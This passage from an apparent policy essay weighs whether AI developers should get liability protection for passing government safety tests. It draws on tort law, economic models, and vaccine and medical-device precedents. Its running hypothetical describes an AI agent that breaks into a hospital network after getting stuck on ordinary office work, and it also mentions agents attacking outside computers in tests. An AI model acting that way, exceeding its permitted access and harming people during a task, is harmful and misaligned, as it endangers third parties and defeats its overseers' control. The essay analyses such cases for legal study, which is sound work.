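Ball limits the protection to misuse because he sees AI as a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. People can use intelligence for almost anything, so almost any misuse is foreseeable, and he fears that developers would pay for a large share of the world's wrongdoing. He also points out that claimants tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an agent sold by a Chinese startup, ran partly on Anthropic's models, so Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit even if the startup was mostly to blame.

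The telephone comparison has two weaknesses. Ball himself notes that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, and AI isn't. He also argues that if agents commit 10,000 frauds a day, acting against the developer may work better than chasing each fraud. Unlike phone companies, which don't listen to calls to catch fraudsters, AI developers already screen conversations for dangerous requests. A developer that took reasonable precautions isn't negligent, even if the harm was foreseeable.

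### Do juries judge worse than experts?

People who know an accident happened tend to think it was more likely than it was. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Among those judging in advance, 24% said it should, while 57% of those who knew a flood had happened said the city had been negligent not to pay for it.

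Hindsight can make a careful developer look careless. Suppose Merrow decides not to spend $2 million to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $500,000, so the decision is reasonable under Hand's formula. But if the loss happens and a jury thinks the chance was 1 in 100, the expected loss becomes $5 million and Merrow looks negligent.

Supporters of protection conclude that experts should decide before anything goes wrong. However, a jury can see a test report written before release even if the law doesn't make it decisive. Judgments made before release can also be wrong. A developer racing to release its model before a competitor does may persuade itself that a 1 in 100 risk is 1 in 1,000.

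Experts are also supposed to weigh a product's benefits against its harms, as Justice Scalia stressed in *Riegel*. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) adds that a jury spends other people's money and is unlikely to consider how its verdict will affect research.

Neither point helps AI developers much, because the AI testing agencies don't weigh benefits against harms. They don't have to estimate, for example, how many patients a model might help to diagnose.

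An agency that weighed both risks and benefits might still do it badly. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 commentary, argues that the FDA is too cautious because people blame it for side effects but not for deaths that occur while a good drug is delayed. Its example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The commentary supports voluntary testing but opposes requiring approval before release. Anyone who takes that view can't easily argue for protection on the grounds that experts have weighed the benefits, because without an approval process no experts would have that job.

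### A precaution that nobody tests for

Suppose Merrow's model has done well in every government test. An engineer then proposes a monitor that would shut down any agent that starts attacking other computers. The agency doesn't check whether developers have one. The monitor would cost $1 million and cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 4% to 1%.

The monitor would prevent $3 million of expected harm for $1 million, so Merrow should buy it. If Merrow is liable for negligence, skipping the monitor exposes it to $4 million in expected damages, so it buys the monitor. If the test results protect it from lawsuits, it saves $1 million by skipping the monitor, and other people face an extra $3 million of expected harm.

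The economist Steven Shavell explained why governments usually need both safety rules and lawsuits. In his 1983 paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the right amount for a company to spend on care is the x that minimises x + p(x)h, where h is the size of the harm and p(x) is the chance of it, which falls as x rises.

A regulator can't see how much harm each company might do, so it sets a single standard, which makes the least dangerous companies spend too much on safety and the most dangerous spend too little. A company that faces lawsuits knows how much harm it might do (h), but it chooses its safety spending (x) to minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where p(x) is the chance of harm, q is the chance that someone sues and y is what the company can afford to pay. If q is low or y is less than h, it spends too little. For example, a developer with only $20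 million would save at most $800,000 in expected damages (4% of $20 million) by buying the $1 million monitor, so it wouldn't buy the monitor even if it had no protection from liability.

Using both regulation and lawsuits is generally better, because lawsuits push the more dangerous companies beyond the official minimum. Shavell gives an example in which companies could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each company to spend about $86 on care. If each company also has a 90% chance of being sued after an accident and has $80,000 to pay damages, the best standard falls to $70. Companies that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm spend only that minimum, and the rest spend more because they fear being sued.

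If companies have just $60,000 and face a 50% chance of being sued, regulation alone works as well as regulation combined with lawsuits. A supporter of protection could use this result to argue that lawsuits might not do much to prevent an AI catastrophe. The damage might cost far more than any developer could pay, and the victims might struggle to trace it to one model.

But in Shavell's model, companies that are safe from lawsuits still have to meet a compulsory standard. A developer protected by a voluntary test might face neither a rule nor a lawsuit, and even weak deterrence from lawsuits is better than none.

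Regulators also sometimes know things that companies don't. For example, UK AISI tests models from several developers, so it may recognise an attack that is new to one of them. It can warn that developer without protecting it from lawsuits.

### A useful model that stays on the shelf

The case for protection is much stronger if a useful model would otherwise never be released. Suppose Merrow has built a model that helps small water companies find leaks. The model is worth $3 million to Merrow and another $10 million to its users, beyond what they pay. Its expected harm is $2 million.

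If courts made Merrow pay for exactly that harm, it would still earn $1 million and release the model. But suppose hindsight and other court errors raise its expected damages to $5 million. Merrow would then lose $2 million by releasing the model, so it would withhold the model. Society would lose $13 million of benefits and avoid $2 million of harm, a net loss of $11 million.

In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) model how court errors can deter companies from making products that society would want, because companies often capture only part of the value they create. If a regulator can identify safe products in advance, limiting damages for them may reduce this deterrence.

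In their model, if the regulator sometimes mistakes dangerous products for safe ones, full immunity makes sense only when even a careless product does more good than harm. Suppose a careless version of the leak-finding model would cause $9 million of expected harm. Its $13 million of benefits would still exceed that, so immunity could be worthwhile. If the careless version would cause $30 million of harm, reducing damages would be better than abolishing them. In the original example, halving Merrow's expected damages to $2.5 million would be enough to get the model released, and victims would still receive some compensation.

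Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full protection might suit vaccines and other drugs but not aircraft maintenance, because a badly maintained plane does more harm than good. An AI agent that can get into a hospital's network seems closer to the aircraft case, since it could also do more harm than good.

They also find that regulation helps only if the regulator is good enough at telling safe products from dangerous ones. AI tests may not be accurate enough for that. In the earlier example, 29% of the models with clean results still had the flaw.

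In the two Merrow examples, saving one useful model is worth $11 million and each skipped monitor costs society $2 million. Protection would therefore do more harm than good if it led to six or more skipped monitors for every model it saved. These numbers are invented, so a supporter would need to show how often developers really withhold models because they fear lawsuits.

The largest developers show little sign of holding back models for fear of lawsuits. OpenAI has kept releasing models while facing dozens of suits. The fear may matter more for small companies and for developers of open models. Ball warns that negligence law could make open-model developers liable almost automatically, because developers can always take more precautions with a closed model.

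### Evidence from vaccines and implants

The best evidence for protection comes from vaccines. In 1975 a dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough) cost 76 cents, two cents more than the version without pertussis. Parents then began suing over brain injuries they blamed on the pertussis component. By 1986, according to Philipson and colleagues, liability made up nearly 96% of the price of the three-disease vaccine.

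Congress responded with a compensation programme that began in 1988. A tax on each dose pays for it, and injured patients must apply to the programme before they can sue the manufacturer. By 1995 the price of the three-disease vaccine, excluding the tax, had fallen by 34%, while the other vaccine's price had risen slightly.

Philipson and colleagues found no sign that vaccines became more dangerous. Five vaccines introduced before the programme had an average of 15.4 reported adverse events per 100,000 doses, compared with 9.3 for eight introduced later, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But this evidence is weak because anyone can report an adverse event, nobody checks whether the vaccine caused it, and the researchers estimated doses from the number of children of the recommended age. They also didn't measure the effect on innovation.

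In exchange for limiting patients' right to sue, the programme also paid successful applicants an average of nearly $1 million each, and they didn't have to prove that anyone had been careless. Ball cites estimates that victims get about 85% of the money in the programme, compared with roughly half in ordinary tort cases. SB 3444 offered no such fund, so a protected developer's victims would have had to sue someone else to get compensation.

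Philipson and colleagues also argue that liability is wasteful only where a compulsory safety standard already requires more care than lawsuits would. They accept that liability may be useful where the regulator enforces its standard poorly. AI testing has no compulsory standard to enforce, so their theory gives little support for protecting AI developers now.

Studies suggest that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. In 1993 W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that American manufacturers with higher liability costs generally did more research, perhaps to make their products safer. Research fell only where liability costs were very high. In 2017 Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents for medical devices fell after states limited damages against doctors and hospitals, possibly because doctors then had less reason to buy safer devices.

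Galasso and Luo's later study of medical implants supports protection. When a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a cheap raw material. DuPont won most of the cases, but defending them was expensive. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and patents for new implants then fell sharply. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of such materials from most of these lawsuits, though patients could still sue if a material didn't meet its specification.

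An AI developer can be in a similar position to DuPont. The debt collector in the hospital case might have paid a few dollars to use a model that led to an $8 million claim. But the developer had far more control over the danger than DuPont did, because it trained the model that decided to break into the hospital, while DuPont sold a simple material that another company turned into an implant.

### Is it too early for a safe harbour?

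In April 2025 Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold sent comments to a group advising California on frontier models. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), they call safe harbours "a risky strategy" because nobody knows how large the risks from AI are or which precautions work best. A safe harbour rewards the precautions that lawmakers know about when they write it, and gives developers much less reason to look for better ones. They add that it would be historically unusual to grant one in return for measures as light as transparency or outside checks.

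Liability doesn't require lawmakers to choose precautions in advance. The developer chooses them, and a court judges that choice later, when people know more. Liability also makes insurance useful. If nobody can sue Merrow, it has no reason to insure against claims, and no insurer will charge it more for being careless.

The best reply is that courts face the same uncertainty. A developer can't easily meet a standard of care that no judge has explained yet. Ball fears that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back months in its competition with China. A private certifier could publish clear standards and update them every year, while an appeal can take longer than a model stays on the market.

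That is a real advantage, but even a standard updated every year will miss some dangers. If Merrow's engineers discovered a new one the month after an audit, Merrow could remain certified without doing anything about it, as long as it wasn't reckless or grossly negligent. Under ordinary negligence law, it would have to take reasonable precautions straight away.

Weil and Arnold see a case for limiting liability in some areas. In medicine, for example, patients often suffer harm even when doctors do everything right, so courts are likely to blame some careful people. They would also let developers and their customers divide the risk by contract. The debt collector could have agreed to take on more of the risk in return for a lower price, but the hospital patient had no chance to bargain with the developer. Ball's safe harbour would stop people like her from suing the developer whenever someone's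 misuse of a model injured them.

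## How would a court use test results if they set only a floor of care?

Both sides could show the results to the jury, which would decide whether a reasonable developer would have done more. A good result would help the developer but wouldn't end the case, and ignoring a bad result would seriously damage its defense. American courts already treat most safety rules roughly this way, and English courts do something similar. But passing a voluntary AI test is weaker evidence than complying with a safety rule.

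### The ordinary American rule

American judges take much of their negligence law from the Restatements, summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 288C of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a defendant who obeyed a statute or regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken more precautions. Section 16 of the Restatement (Third) on physical harm keeps this rule and treats compliance as evidence of care. It also protects a defendant who omitted a precaution because the law forbade it.

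Courts give more weight to breaking a safety rule than to obeying one. Under Section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person is negligent if they violate a safety statute without an excuse and the statute aims to prevent that type of accident and protect people like the victim. A driver who hits someone while doing 80 in a 60 zone is therefore negligent, but a driver who does 60 in thick fog may also be negligent despite obeying the limit.

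The Restatement on products liability has the same imbalance. Under section 4, a product that breaks a safety rule is defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses. Section 4(b) lets the jury consider compliance, again only for that risk, but compliance doesn't rule out a defect. Similarly, under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, which NMOneSource publishes as *Ordinary care; evidence*, compliance with government rules is evidence of ordinary care, "but it is not conclusive".

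Courts sometimes accept the legal minimum as enough. Jorge Ramirez was less than four months old when his mother gave him children's aspirin for a cold. He developed Reye's syndrome, which left him blind and severely disabled. The package warned about the syndrome only in English, but his mother read only Spanish, and the manufacturer knew Spanish speakers were an important part of its market. In *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993), the California Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer. Federal and state law required warnings in English, and the FDA had specified much of the wording. The court thought legislators and agencies were better placed to decide when a company should add other languages.

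According to a comment on section 4, this makes sense when the rule is recent and addresses the very issue in dispute, and when the agency adopted it through a full, fair and expert process. If the company withheld information from the agency, compliance deserves little or no weight. A developer would struggle to show that an AI test with a secret standard meets any of these conditions.

### The tugs without radios

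A company can't escape liability just by doing what its competitors do. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage in Delaware around midnight, in fair weather. The evening radio forecast had warned of strong winds, but neither tug had a proper receiver. Each lost a barge in the gale that followed. Four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon, partly because of an earlier, milder forecast.

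In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for not supplying its tugs with radios. The owner had followed the custom of the trade, since only one towing line supplied them, but a suitable set was cheap and fairly reliable. Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". The case was technically about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but courts have long applied its reasoning to negligence.

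If every leading AI developer took the same government test and none of them monitored its agents, a developer could not defend itself by showing that the others didn't monitor theirs either. The family in the hospital case would still have to show that monitoring was affordable and effective at the time, as the radios were.

### Is a voluntary test a legal requirement?

No statute requires American developers to take CAISSI's test, so section 14 doesn't apply to a developer that declines it, and a developer that accepts it hasn't complied with a legal requirement. The June executive order doesn't change this because it creates no enforceable rights.

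The tests have no pass mark, so at present they don't set a floor of care. A legislature or a court would have to create one, and it would probably be based on a developer's conduct rather than its model's test scores. For instance, a court could rule that a reasonable developer of a frontier model offers it for testing and acts on what the testers find.

Until then, a test result would enter a lawsuit much as an outside engineer's inspection report does. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported technology cases to see how courts treat standards of all kinds, from regulations to company policies. They found that compliance is "almost never conclusive" and that noncompliance is "rarely sufficient by itself". Judges ask whether the standard fits the defendant and the risk, whether it reflects what people knew at the time,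 and whether an expert can explain it reliably. (The survey was researched and drafted with ChatGPT's help, so the general pattern is safer to rely on than any single citation.)

Hurwitz and Lu also doubt that early AI standards will carry much weight, because an industry's standard is valuable mainly when it sums up years of experience with accidents. A Lawfare article is somewhat more favorable to developers, suggesting that compliance with government AI standards could be persuasive evidence of reasonable care, though not automatic proof.

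The family may have trouble getting all the relevant evidence into court. Under federal evidence rules, courts generally admit the findings of an official investigation unless they look untrustworthy. But Commerce Department rules restrict when the department's employees can testify in private lawsuits, so the jury might see a CAISI report without hearing from anyone who wrote it.

### Britain and the European Union

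In English negligence cases, obeying a safety rule is also good evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't rule out liability. In *Bux v Slough Metals* (1973), a foundry had given a worker the goggles that regulations required. He didn't wear them, and molten metal injured him. The Court of Appeal held the foundry partly responsible because it should have pressed him to wear them.

But official guidance can protect an ordinary employer. Stephanie Baker lost some of her hearing working in a clothing factory where the noise stayed below the 90-decibel limit in a government code of practice. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), the UK Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. Two larger companies were liable from an earlier date because they knew more about the danger. Frontier developers know far more about their models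 than any official does, so on this reasoning an English judge could expect them to go beyond a government test.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. Taking a voluntary test doesn't give a developer the defence for defects caused by complying with a legal requirement. A clean result might support the defence that scientific and technical knowledge at the time would not have let a producer discover the defect. But UK AISI's failure to find a weakness doesn't prove that nobody could have found it. The act may not cover AI models, since it was written for physical goods and electricity. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began reviewing the act in 2025.

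Two cases about artificial hips show how much weight regulatory approval can carry under the act. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), the steel shaft of a patient's artificial hip snapped about three years after his operation. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), more than 300 patients complained that metal hips had shed debris into the surrounding tissue. The patients lost both cases. The judges treated compliance with the regulations as relevant and potentially powerful evidence of safety, but not as an automatic defence.

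European law had required an independent body to assess those hips against published safety requirements before anyone could sell them. No comparable law applies to UK AISI's test, so a judge would have much less reason to defer to it. The judge in *Gee* also held the hips to the level of safety that people could expect when they were sold, but considered what people had learned about them since. Similarly, a family could use later accidents to show how dangerous a model already was when it came out, even if the test had found no problems.

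Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. The court also presumes a defect if the company refuses an order to disclose relevant evidence. But a company that follows every requirement gets no presumption that its product is safe. The EU's AI Act does presume that developers who follow certain official standards comply with the act, but Hurwitz and Lu stress that this presumption does not govern liability for injuries.

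### Three versions of the hospital case

Suppose Merrow made the model that the debt collector used. Before its release, a government agency offered to test whether agents running on it attack outside computers when they get stuck on ordinary office work.

In the first version, Merrow declines because the test would delay the release by three weeks. The refusal proves nothing about what Merrow knew unless its emails show that it expected a bad result. The offer is better evidence that the harm was foreseeable, because Merrow learned from it that experts took this risk seriously. The family could also argue that Merrow failed to take reasonable care, because careful developers accept such offers. A Lawfare article notes that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Merrow would have a decent reply if it had paid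 a private tester to do the same work.

The family also has to prove that the refusal made a difference. Suppose the test finds 60% of such weaknesses, and Merrow would have fixed 90% of the ones it learned about. Testing would then have had a 54% chance of preventing the death, just enough for a court that asks whether prevention was more likely than not. If the test finds only half of such weaknesses, the chance falls to 45%, and the family could lose even if refusing was careless.

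In the second version, Merrow accepts, and the agents attack outside computers in 6 of 200 runs. Merrow releases the model unchanged. The report proves that Merrow knew about the weakness, and it makes the harm plainly foreseeable, even though nobody had mentioned hospitals. Courts usually require that the defendant could foresee the general type of harm, not the exact chain of events.

This still doesn't prove that the release was careless. Under Hand's formula, that depends on whether the fix would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. Merrow might also show that the agency tested a version without its usual safeguards, or that Merrow had added a monitor that stopped nearly all such attacks. If Merrow did nothing about the danger, many American states would let the jury add punitive damages for consciously disregarding it. English courts rarely award such damages for negligence.

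The report would matter much less if it described a weakness in another area. A finding that the model gave dangerous answers about chemistry proves very little about hospital networks. Merrow's lawyers would ask the judge to exclude such a finding because the jury might punish Merrow for a risk unrelated to the case.

In the third version, the agents complete 1,000 office tasks without attacking anyone, and then the debt collector's agent breaks into the hospital. The clean result shows that this test gave Merrow no warning, though its own engineers may have seen something. The result doesn't make the harm unforeseeable, since people test for risks they can foresee.

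A clean test result is mainly useful as evidence of care. Suppose that before the test, Merrow's engineers put the chance of a $100 million accident at 1%, for an expected loss of $1 million. An extra safeguard costing $600,000 was then worth buying. If the clean result reasonably lowered their estimate to 0.4%, the expected loss fell to $400,000, and Merrow could reasonably leave the safeguard out. The family would have to challenge the estimate or identify a cheaper precaution. A developer that took the test seriously could well win this case without any special protection.

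If the debt collector had retrained the model, the clean result would be worse evidence about the agent that caused the harm, but Merrow might be less to blame. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that companies adapting someone else's model can unintentionally weaken its safety features, and may know too little about the original model to notice.

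### Would companies stop looking for dangers?

In the second version, the agency's report is the family's best evidence, so a cynical lawyer might advise Merrow to refuse all tests. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, but expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This is especially worrying because society depends heavily on developers to find those risks.

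Some evidence suggests that juries punish companies for having studied the risks of their products. In a study published in 2000, W. Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors different versions of cases about dangerous products. The jurors tended to award higher punitive damages against companies that had analysed the risks and costs before deciding against a safety improvement.

A company can also be liable if it stays ignorant of a risk, because negligence covers what it should have known. Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation for more than 30 years and developed two fatal diseases. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld his verdict against the manufacturers, which had never tested how their products affected the workers who used them. The court held that a manufacturer must know its product as well as an expert would and has a duty to test it.

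Whether Merrow avoids the test therefore depends on how likely a court is to blame it for not testing. Suppose the test costs $500,000 and there is a 20% chance that the model has a serious flaw. The test would find the flaw, and fixing it would cost $1 million. If Merrow didn't fix it, the flaw would cause $10 million of expected harm.

Testing and fixing would cost Merrow $700,000 on average and prevent $2 million of harm, so Merrow should test. If it skips the test, it expects to pay $2 million multiplied by the chance that a court finds the omission careless. Testing is therefore cheaper for Merrow only if that chance is above 35%. At 20%, for example, Merrow would expect to pay $400,000, which is less than the cost of testing and fixing.

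In this example Merrow has little to fear from a bad result, because the company would fix the flaw. The objection is stronger when a fix is very expensive. If the fix cost $12 million and prevented $10 million of harm, releasing the model without it could be reasonable under Hand's formula. But the family's lawyers could still tell the jury that Merrow knew about the danger and chose to save money, so Merrow might prefer not to know.

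A similar problem affects written policies. Lawyers writing in Corporate Compliance Insights warn that plaintiffs may use a company's AI policies to argue that it fell short of its own standard. They advise companies to adopt policies they can carry out. That advice is sensible, but it could lead a nervous developer to promise less.

Compulsory testing would address refusals directly and create a legal floor, so a court could treat an unexcused refusal as negligence under section 14. Ramakrishnan favours regulation before release, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate risks properly. But a compulsory government test wouldn't stop a developer from cutting back its own research unless the law also required that research and its disclosure.

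Legislators could instead limit the use of results in court, as American highway law has done for decades. Congress was concerned that states would not study dangerous roads if crash victims could use the studies to sue them, so it barred the use of material compiled for certain federal safety programmes. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a man whose wife had died in a crash wanted records about the intersection where it happened. The county had sought federal safety money for that intersection. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but read it as allowing plaintiffs to use information that other agencies had collected for their own purposes.

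A similar rule for AI could keep the agency's report out of court but leave Merrow's own logs and emails available. The family could also hire an expert to test the model, but they might still lose the clearest proof that Merrow had ignored a warning. A narrower rule could protect the report for a short repair period, say 30 days, and only if the developer held back the release or limited the model's use in the meantime. The protection would end if the developer didn't fix the problem in that time.

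The remaining option is to treat refusal as evidence of carelessness. Courts can do this without a new statute, and it would raise the 20% chance in the example. But the agencies test only a few dozen models a year, so many developers will never get an offer. Refusal should count only if an agency offered a relevant test and the developer had no good reason to decline. It also shouldn't lead the jury to assume that the test would have gone badly. American judges sometimes let jurors assume that evidence a company destroyed would have hurt its case, but a developer that refuses a test hasn't destroyed any evidence.

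The leading developers already give the agencies access without any promise of protection from liability, so the greater danger may be that companies skip internal tests, which they can do without refusing an agency's request.

### Can a floor become a ceiling?

Jurors may treat a government test as approval, whatever the judge tells them. Curtis, a lawyer in Maine, writes in *Proving Negligence In the Face of a Defendant’s Compliance with Government Regulations* that jury research shows jurors give compliance with regulations significant weight.

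In Pennsylvania, jurors in strict liability cases about a product's design don't hear this evidence. Michael Sullivan fell through a mobile scaffold when its platform collapsed. The manufacturer wanted to show that the scaffold met the standards of the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA. The trial judge refused to allow it, and the lawyers covered the certification stickers on a sample scaffold before the jury inspected it. While deliberating, the jurors asked whether OSHA inspects every product on the market. The judge told them not to consider OSHA, and they awarded Sullivan $2.5 million. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023). Most other states would not require courts to exclude such evidence.

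The jurors' question shows how easily people might assume that an agency has checked more than it has. An AI developer that told a jury "the government tested our model" could benefit from the same mistake. The judge could reduce this risk by telling jurors exactly what the agency tested, and that the agency did not approve the model or set a passing standard.

Companies may also do only the safety work needed to pass the test. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) cites a warning about "liability-washing", in which a company seeks an outside audit mainly to escape liability. A developer has a reason to spend its safety budget on the dangers the agency measures, even if others are worse.

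A clean result could also keep some cases from being filed. American injury lawyers often work for a share of whatever their client wins. A one-third share of the family's $8 million claim would be about $2.7 million. If the case would cost $1 million to bring, the lawyer needs at least a 37.5% chance of winning to break even. A clean test that cut the chance from 50% to 30% would make the case a bad investment, even though the law still allowed the claim. This effect wouldn't show up in Hurwitz and Lu's survey, because a case that nobody brings never becomes a reported decision.

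## What would testing need before it could support stronger protection?

Testing would need legal force, a published safety standard, and reliable findings about the risk that caused the harm. Today's tests are voluntary and have no pass mark, so they can't justify much protection. Barring punitive damages against developers that tell the testers everything could work fairly soon, because it doesn't depend on how accurate the tests are. Full immunity would require testing far beyond what any government can now do with a general-purpose model.

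### What each protection would require

Drug and device law suggests five conditions: mandatory review, a safety standard fixed in advance, a finding on the specific risk in dispute, full information, and duties after release. Weaker protection takes less from the victim, so testing needn't meet all five to support it.

| Protection | What the family in the hospital case would lose | What the testing would need |
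|---|---|---|
| Bar on punitive damages | Any award meant to punish the developer | Full disclosure to the testers, and a fix or a written reason for each problem they find |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Close cases, if the law demands stronger proof than usual | Full disclosure, a published standard, and a finding on the risk from a very accurate test |
| Complete defence for one tested risk | The whole claim, if the finding covers break-ins like this one | All five conditions for that risk |
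| Full immunity | The whole claim, whatever the cause | All five conditions for every serious risk, and a fund for victims |

New Jersey already has two of these protections for drugs. It bars punitive damages if the FDA approved the drug, unless the manufacturer knowingly withheld or misrepresented required information. It also presumes that an FDA-approved warning was adequate, but patients can rebut this. John McDarby had a heart attack after taking the painkiller Vioxx and sued Merck, its manufacturer. In 2008 a state appeals court upheld $4.5 million in compensation for McDarby and his wife despite this presumption. But the court threw out $9 million in punitive damages because it concluded that federal law left the FDA to decide whether Merck had misled the agency. An AI statute could avoid that result by letting courts decide whether a developer concealed information.

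A bar on punitive damages suits AI testing well, because a developer that shows the testers its worst internal results and acts on their findings is hardly disregarding a danger. Mock jurors have punished companies for having studied a risk, and the bar would help with that problem too. If a jury put the family's loss at $8 million and wanted to add $20 million as punishment, the developer would not have to pay the $20 million, and the family would still receive the full $8 million. A developer that disclosed a serious flaw and then released the model unchanged, with no good reason, should not get this protection.

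A strong presumption needs a much better test, because courts see only the models that have hurt someone. In the earlier example, 500 of 1,000 models have a dangerous flaw and the test wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. If the test catches 95% of the flawed models, 25 flawed models and 490 sound ones get clean results. Suppose 20% of flawed models cause a serious accident, compared with 1% of sound models. About five flawed models and five sound ones with clean results would then cause serious accidents. So if a model with a clean result causes a serious accident, there is about a 50% chance that it had the flaw.

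If the test catches 60% of flawed models, there is an 89% chance that a model that passed and then caused an accident was flawed. The test would have to catch about 99% of flawed models before sound ones accounted for four in five of these accidents. A careful developer can miss a flaw, so these figures don't settle who should win. But they are a good reason not to demand extra proof from the family just because the model passed.

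A complete defence for one risk makes most sense when a model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose Merrow sells a small customer-service model. A government agency gives the model good tools and further training, tries hard to make it design a pathogen, and fails. A published finding could then protect Merrow from claims that the model helped someone make a pathogen, until Merrow changes the model or someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities. But few people would bring such a claim over a small customer-service model. The defence would matter far more to the developer of a frontier model that does have the ability, and the finding would then have to cover the model's safeguards, which attackers keep learning to beat.

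### The hardest condition

The hardest condition to meet is that testing produce a reliable finding on the specific risk in dispute. Congress could pass a statute that makes testing compulsory, requires disclosure and imposes duties after release, but a statute can't create a measurement that researchers don't yet know how to make. In a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan similarly objects that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint depend on methods "that do not yet exist".

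The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill on frontier models, would set a standard based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks in a similar way, but the standard would be harder to apply to an AI model. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits and might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. An assessor who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 gets an expected loss of $1 billion and passes the model. Another who puts it at 1 in 20 gets $50 billion and fails it. The FDA can often narrow such a disagreement with a trial on several thousand patients, but nobody can repeat a catastrophe thousands of times to measure its probability.

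In the hospital case, an agency would have to find that agents running on the model almost never attack outside computers during office work. How often they do so depends on each customer's tools and instructions, so the agency could make this finding for a few common set-ups long before it could make it for every possible product.

### Does FDA-style approval suit AI?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine this question in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and can't sell the product until the government licenses it, based at least partly on the results. They think a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

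An AI model is hard to define as a product. A drug is a molecule at a certain dose, while a model can get new tools, instructions and further training every month. Nobody has a complete list of what might go wrong with a frontier model, let alone the odds, whereas researchers running a drug trial know to watch the liver and the heart and can count what happens. Some risks can also spread, as when one person publishes a jailbreak and thousands use it. Finally, many parties share the work. In the hospital case, one company trained the model and another built the agent, so a licence for the model would have covered only part of what went wrong.

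Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval. They expect better testing methods, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, to solve some of these problems.

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, is more hopeful, and copies the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs, more than the FDA. For Merrow the scheme would work like this:

1. Before training a model above a computing threshold, Merrow applies for authorisation. It describes the model, the timetable, the abilities it expects and its security measures.
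2. While Merrow trains the model under supervision, the regulator lists the requirements for legal release, and Merrow plans an experiment to show that it meets each one.
3. After training, Merrow performs the experiments and the regulator checks them.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a card stating how Merrow may release it and what Merrow must keep doing afterwards.

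This answers some of Carpenter and Ezell's objections. The card defines the product, because any other use of the model would need a new decision. Starting before training also covers models that a company never means to sell, such as the OpenAI prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But Salvador says that writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments for each remain open problems. The scheme therefore provides a procedure for making the findings that liability protection would depend on, but not the findings themselves.

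Aviation is also an awkward precedent for liability protection. Salvador praises the FAA's record of two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024 (a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025), but plane makers achieved that record while people could still sue them. After David Sikkelee died in a Cessna crash, his widow sued the engine's manufacturer over its design. The manufacturer argued that FAA approval blocked the claim, but a federal appeals court held in 2016 that certification doesn't by itself displace state product liability law.

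Other supporters of approval argue that it would create the missing methods. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that can't sell without evidence will produce it. This seems right, and it is a strong argument for compulsory testing but a weak one for immunity, because the first models through the process would be tested before anyone had time to improve the tests.

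*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model for review could do more harm than holding back a drug, because so many industries would use the model. It also argues that only large companies can afford a long review. This second objection has less force against a law that covers only large companies. The July text of the FRONTIER Act keeps its strictest assessments for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The concern about delay is harder to dismiss, so an approval system would need short deadlines, which American free-speech law may require anyway.

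### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment makes courts suspicious of any rule that requires the government's permission to speak, which lawyers call a prior restraint. If releasing a model is a form of speech, requiring a licence to release one might be unconstitutional.

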